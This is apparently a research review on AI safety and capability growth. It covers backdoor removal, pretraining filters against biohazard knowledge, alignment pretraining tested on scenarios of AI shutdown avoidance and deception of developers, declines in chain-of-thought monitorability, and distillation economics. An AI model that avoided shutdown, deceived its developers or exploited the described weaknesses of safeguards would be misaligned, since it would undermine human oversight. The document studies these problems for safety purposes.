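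The effort needed to remove a harmful behavior also depends on what developers know about it. Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. When the trigger was known, training on 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor. General safety training without knowledge of the trigger failed to remove it at four of five model sizes. The experiments were small and used simple two-choice tests, and Canale makes no claim about frontier models.

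### Hazardous knowledge left out of pretraining

Pretraining data affects general capability, and controlled experiments suggest that it can also have a lasting effect on safety. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on unfiltered text and, for others, removed documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strict filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining.

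The researchers tested the models on questions about potentially dangerous biology. Always choosing the longest answer gave 46% accuracy on the original set, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a format in which the model rated each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance in it. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general abilities.

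O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. A few hundred steps of training can usually undo those safeguards. One of them, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Even training on ordinary encyclopaedia text soon defeated it, but training on the same text did not restore the filtered models' knowledge.

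In this experiment, a low starting level of hazardous knowledge predicted a low level after identical further training. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models might not last indefinitely, however. If the removed documents were of average length, the filter took out about 42 billion tokens, and the attack put back less than 1% of that amount. (Many of the removed documents were probably harmless, because the researchers deliberately filtered too much.) The filtered models also performed well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, and no safeguard withstood such a passage combined with further training.

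### Pretraining on stories about AI

Filtering removes information a model could learn. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pretraining text can also change how a model tends to behave. It compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. For two of them, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AI systems behaving badly or well.

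The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving a developer. They had written the synthetic documents to match one set of scenarios and held back a second set. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices before any further training.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-back scenarios |
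|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51 | 40 |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9 | 6 |

The improvement from training on text about well-behaved AI extended to the held-back scenarios, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. The harm from training on text about badly behaved AI did not extend to those scenarios.

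All four models then received the same SFT, followed by direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, on the scenarios with matching documents, the unfiltered model made misaligned choices 34% of the time and the model with positive documents 9%. The gap narrowed from 36 points to 25, and in log-odds from 2.1 to 1.7. The unfiltered model, which had started worse, therefore improved more but remained well behind. The two gaps are not strictly comparable, because the later test included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

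The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI had the worst starting score but a better final score than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behaviour can make that behaviour easier for later training to target. A worse starting score predicted a worse final score in one comparison and a better one in another, even though the later training was identical.

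Adding positive documents only in the last 1% of base training, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens, gave a final rate of 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout. Developers may therefore be able to get most of the benefit without starting again from scratch. Models with the positive documents scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven capability benchmarks.

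More targeted later training might have closed more of the gap, because the safety examples used after pretraining mostly concerned harmful requests from users, while the test scenarios involved deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. Tice and colleagues did not test RL, and they trained each version only once. Their unfiltered model also came from the same pretraining run as the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance*, so any peculiarity of that run would affect both studies.

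### Developers' reports in 2026

Developers' reports cover much larger models but lack such controls. In 2026, OpenAI said that chain-of-thought monitorability, or how well an observer can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5.

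Successive models differ in their pretraining data, RL and safety training as well as in capability, so a decline in safety from one model to the next does not by itself show that higher capability caused it. Suppose higher capability raises the rate of some failure by 4 percentage points. If better safety training lowers it by 3 points, the measured rate will rise by 1 point. If the training lowers it by 5 points, the measured rate will fall by 1 point, even though capability had the same effect in both cases.

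The measurements may also change, because evaluators often design harder tests for a more capable model. Ratings like "low" are judgements on a scale with few levels, so a slight change near a boundary looks the same as a large one. To isolate the effect of starting capability, a developer would have to give a weaker and a stronger checkpoint identical safety training and run the same tests on both.

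### Assumptions about how fast safety research works

Whether slowing AI development makes it safer depends on how much protection safety research produces in the extra time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, adds safety research to the capability equation from the 18-month scenario described earlier. A developer divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research, which builds up a stock of safety knowledge S:

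dS/dt = σ × y(s)

hazard = hazard without safety knowledge × e^(−S)

The hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophic loss of control over AI. The share of compute spent on safety is s, and σ is how much knowledge a month of research adds when s is at its usual 5%. The function y(s) describes how learning changes with s. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard.

Gan assumes that half of normal learning needs no dedicated compute and that the rest rises with the square root of the safety share:

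y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05)

Moving all compute into safety research would therefore multiply the safety share by 20 but speed up learning only 2.7-fold.

The starting stock of safety knowledge does not affect how fast S grows in this model. If two developers do the same research but one starts with enough extra knowledge to halve its hazard, its hazard stays half the other's at any given capability and pace of development. Economists call this a level effect. This result depends on the assumption that knowledge gained from today's models protects equally well against later, stronger ones.

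Starting capability doesn't speed up safety research in the main scenario either, because σ stays constant while capability research becomes ten times as productive. Gan notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes current models have made safety research far more productive, but that belief doesn't give a value for σ.

Gan sets σ at 0.086, which means that a month of research at the usual share removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan derives this value from two judgements by the AI Futures Project, which put the chance of catastrophe at 75% at full speed and about 40% if outside assessors could limit each company's risk. Gan treats the second case as a 12-month pause at the start. A 75% chance corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39 and a 40% chance to 0.51, of which 0.02 arises during the pause itself. The knowledge gained in the pause must therefore cut the remaining hazard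 from 1.39 to 0.49, or by 8.3% a month for 12 months.

The result depends heavily on the second judgement. With the same formula, a 60% chance of catastrophe after the pause would imply that a month of research removes only 3.6% of later hazard, and a 20% chance would imply 14.5%. Gan calculates that if the productivity of safety research were less than 57% of the fitted value, no division of compute could keep the hazard below the scenario's ceiling of about 5% a month without delaying development by more than a year.

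Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces hazard. The closest measurements, such as Canale's, are of the training effort needed to change particular behaviours. There is no established way to convert a reduction in sycophancy or false answers into a lower chance of catastrophe.

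## Where the comparison with economic growth fails

Gan's equation for safety knowledge and the regressions on developers' scores both resemble the tools of growth economics. But a model differs from a country's capital in several ways, so some conclusions that are sound for countries don't apply to AI.

### What a developer keeps

In Solow's model, a country that loses 5% of its capital each year keeps the other 95%, so next year's income depends heavily on this year's capital. An AI developer can abandon its best model and train a replacement while keeping its chips, data, code, staff and what it has learned from experiments. These resources are the closest equivalents of capital, and the current model's score is only a rough sign of how much of them the developer has.

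A developer with plentiful resources can release a disappointing model. Its next model will probably be much better, and the improvement will look like a weak developer catching up.

Luck in training runs creates a false slope much as luck in test scores does, but retesting doesn't remove it, because a model from an unlucky run really is worse. Suppose differences in lasting resources give developers' scores a standard deviation of 20 points, and luck in individual training runs adds variation with a standard deviation of 10. By the earlier formula, the false slope is −100/500, or −0.2, however many questions the test contains. The variation between runs may well be large, given the 41-fold differences in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found.

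Developers can reuse part of an old model in its successor. OpenAI reportedly built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington security think tank CNAS, adds that developers can feed the skills a model gains in later training back into the pretraining of the next one. The comparison with capital works best for a single model in training, because its weights carry over from each step to the next.

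### Copying weights and outputs

Any number of developers can use the same model weights at once, whereas a machine can work in only one place at a time. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. If one developer's best model scores 20 and another's scores 50, and both switch to a downloaded model that scores 70, they gain 50 and 20 points. The slope of gain on starting score is then exactly −1. The starting score predicts the gain perfectly, but only because both developers end at 70 regardless of their earlier models.

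Leading developers usually keep their weights private but sell access to their models' outputs, which makes distillation possible. Distillation originally meant training a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. People now use the term more loosely for training on text written by a stronger model.

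Alibaba used both methods to make six of its smaller models, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Each student first trained on answers from larger Qwen models, which gave it basic reasoning skills. It then wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. The teacher's probabilities show how plausible the alternatives to each token were, which ordinary text does not. Customers of a closed model generally see only its text, so the second method is mostly available to developers that have the teacher's weights.

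Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, describe the student's quality with this formula:

student's quality = q_max − k/n^t

Here n is the number of tokens distilled from the leader, k measures how inefficiently the student learns from them, and t, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the returns diminish. The ceiling, q_max, is below the leader's quality. If q_max is 80, k is 60 and t is 0.5, the student reaches 74 with 100 units of data and 79.4 with 10,000. If a better leader raises the ceiling by 10 points, the student finishes 10 points higher with the same data, regardless of its starting score.

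The follower's gain therefore depends on the leader's level as well as its own, so a regression that includes only the follower's starting score omits part of the cause. The gain can also depend on the leader's price. In the model, when the leader is cheap, the follower distils more as the leader's price rises, because it has to compete on quality. Above some price, the follower distils less, because it can win customers by charging less than the leader.

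Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured the leader's influence directly. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and varied the teacher and the student separately. Their fitted law has the form:

student's loss = teacher's loss + imitation error

The imitation error falls as the student gets larger or trains on more data, but rises when the teacher becomes too capable for the student to imitate well. For example, improving the teacher's loss from 2.6 to 2.4 might raise the error from 0.1 to 0.2, but the student's loss would still fall from 2.7 to 2.6. Improving the teacher's loss again to 2.2 might raise the error to 0.45, and the student's loss would rise to 2.65. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss.

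A stronger teacher therefore doesn't always help its student. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that stronger teachers had no consistent advantage on tasks where distillation worked poorly, and that some students scored lower after distillation than before. Students can also surpass their teachers. In experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, some students achieved a lower loss than their teachers. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion parameters overtook a teacher with 8 billion on logic puzzles.

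Raman and colleagues found no such influence of a stronger rival in the leaderboard data. But their regression didn't separate developers that copied from those that didn't, so it can't rule out a strong effect on the copiers.

### How much copying is worth

Small experiments show that distillation can produce large gains, but the gains vary greatly between tests. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a Llama model with 3 billion parameters solved 0.8% of a set of school maths problems before training and 3.4% after training on questions and final answers. Training on worked solutions from one of three commercial models raised this to 52–55%. On MATH, a harder set, the worked solutions added only 1 to 5 points to the 11% the model reached with answers alone.

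Distillation can also be faster than RL. In the reverse-distillation experiments, a student with 1.7 billion parameters started at 10% on a mathematics competition and passed 41% within 150 training updates. RL alone reached about 25% after 150 updates and 35% after 240. The comparison doesn't count the teacher's own training, which already included RL on the same kind of task.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) collects results for DeepSeek-R1 and four Qwen2.5 models distilled from it. The scores are percentages, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

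| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student kept most of the teacher's score on MATH, but on GPQA's science questions it scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed for these students' scores several-fold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. For a broad range of abilities, it guesses that the reduction is several-fold, probably less than tenfold. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo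 3's training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction.

Such savings would matter a great deal to developers with little compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Copying a capability can also take very little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers fine-tuning highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading systems.

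Whether distillation explains the progress of Chinese developers is much more disputed. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, calls distillation the core of six companies' development strategy. Some of its details are puzzling. For example, it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1, so DeepSeek could have used it only for later versions of those models.

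Two researchers who work on training models think outsiders overrate distillation. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that distilled examples mainly give a model its first successes, after which RL on the model's own attempts produces the large gains. DeepSeek trained a version of R1 with RL alone, though less efficiently. Beren's employer distils other companies' models, which gives him direct experience but perhaps also a reason to defend the practice. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks distillation contributes a shrinking share of final performance as developers scale up RL. He doubts that Claude Fable 5 affected Moonshot's Kimi K3, given the timing of their releases, but the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train K3.

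Nobody has the data to settle this. CNAS notes that a direct test would require training the same frontier model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It cites an estimate that three Chinese companies extracted 150 billion to 400 billion tokens from Claude, compared with about 6.4 billion in R1's entire supervised fine-tuning dataset. Those figures don't measure how much the companies' models improved. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called the gains "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not quantify them precisely.

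Distillation also saves compute only if a teacher model already exists. When Busbridge and colleagues counted the compute used to train the teacher, ordinary training always produced a better model for the same total. Even when they didn't count it, ordinary training matched distillation once the student had enough compute.

Copying narrows a gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If it halves both developers' compute needs, a tenfold difference in compute is still tenfold. Epoch AI points out that staff and published ideas move in both directions. Model outputs may also move both ways, since Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports a claim that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. Leaders can also withhold their best models from the public. In Gan's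 model of two rival countries, how fast knowledge spreads determines how many months the leader could halt and still be ahead.

### Scores without prices

Economists can add a country's wheat and steel together because both have prices, but benchmark scores have no common unit. If a new model gains 10 points on MATH and loses 5 on GPQA, no market price determines whether it has improved overall. Researchers also retire benchmarks once the best models approach full marks, so any long record of progress has to combine different tests.

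The Epoch Capabilities Index does this, but what a point means is still unclear. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* gives approximate values read from a chart of the index. American models' lead over Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then rose to 9 by November 2025. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, these leads equal roughly 55-fold, 1.6-fold and 4-fold differences in effective compute.

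Compute is a more meaningful unit than index points, but it doesn't fully replace prices, because the amount of compute that a capability gain corresponds to depends on the test. The same distilled students showed a several-fold compute saving on GPQA and a vastly larger one on MATH. A finding that weaker developers gain more therefore depends on the choice and weighting of benchmarks, and it is also subject to the floor and ceiling problems described earlier.

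### Growth without a steady state

In Solow's model, economies that start behind catch up because growth slows as an economy approaches its long-run path. AI developers have shown no clear sign of approaching such a path. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and at that pace new purchases soon far exceed the compute a developer started with.

Suppose two developers start with 10 units and 1 unit of computing hardware. Both retire a fifth of their stock each year, and both buy 4 units in the first year, 20 in the second and 100 in the third. They then have 123.7 and 119.1 units, so the tenfold lead has shrunk to 4% because they bought equal amounts. If each had bought in proportion to its existing stock, the tenfold ratio would have lasted. Every chip in this example is equally useful, but an economist who saw only the starting stocks and the growth rates might infer strongly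 diminishing returns.

Growth theory does have models without a steady state. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, consider an economy in which AI can replace human workers, so that investment can expand the workforce as well as the stock of machines:

output = A × K^a

A is the level of technology and K is the stock of capital, including computers that do the work of people. Growth keeps accelerating if a, the exponent on K in the production function, plus the return to research (λ/β in Jones's equation) is greater than 1. One estimate of that return for the American economy is 0.32, so a would have to be above 0.68.

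A higher starting level then speeds growth, the opposite of Solow's prediction. For example, if the yearly increase in output is proportional to output raised to the power 1.5, an economy with twice the output has a 41% higher growth rate. This result requires AI that can substitute for workers across the economy, so it doesn't describe today's competition between developers. Still, dropping the steady-state assumption changes the sign of the starting level's expected effect as well as its size.

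### Investment that follows success

Solow took the saving rate as fixed, but investors in AI respond to results. *GATE* includes this response in its equations. Automation raises output, and the extra output pays for more AI investment and makes that investment more attractive. An optional part of *GATE* also lets investors revise their beliefs about what compute can achieve as they see results. Investors could therefore fund more compute for the developer of a strong AI model before the model has earned much revenue.

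Controlling for compute growth can then change the sign of the estimated relationship between starting capability and later gains. Suppose a developer starts 10 points ahead. Diminishing returns reduce its next gain by 2 points, but its reputation attracts funding for extra compute that adds 6. The regression slope is +0.4 without compute growth and −0.2 with compute growth held fixed. If investors also have private knowledge that the next model will be good, funding partly reflects the expected gain, and neither slope has a clear meaning.

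Export controls on chips restrict Chinese developers by location rather than by benchmark score. But a comparison before and after the controls would still combine the effect of losing compute with the effects of the developers' responses, which according to CNAS include smuggling chips, renting foreign hardware and distilling American models.

### What carries over

An economist could reply that cross-country studies have most of these faults too. National income is not a stock either, and only partly reflects a country's capital, skills and institutions. Countries copy each other's technology, as Nelson and Phelps assumed, so they are not independent cases. Prices differ between countries, and statisticians must value goods that did not exist in the starting year. Investment responds to growth, and long-run paths can differ between countries, as Pesaran and Smith stress.

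The reply is fair, but the faults are more severe in AI because developers catch up and replace their models so quickly. Barro's usual estimate of conditional catch-up implies that halving a gap between countries would take 35 years, while open-weight developers have matched leading models within months. Factories can last for decades, but a developer may replace its flagship model several times in two years.

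Several ideas from growth theory still apply despite these objections. Diminishing returns appear in the power laws for compute and in Sen and colleagues' assumptions about distilled data. There are also thresholds, since RL can't improve a model that has no successes to reinforce. Many people can use one discovery at once, and this is even more true of model weights than of most inventions, because a copy works without anyone having to understand it.

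Machine learning researchers can also assign starting levels by experiment. Busbridge and colleagues assigned the leader's level too, by giving student models of the same size teachers of different quality. Economists can't run the equivalent experiment, which would give otherwise identical poor countries different rich countries to learn from. CNAS recommends more controlled experiments on distillation, across different methods and model sizes, to provide reference points for the frontier even if the results don't transfer exactly.
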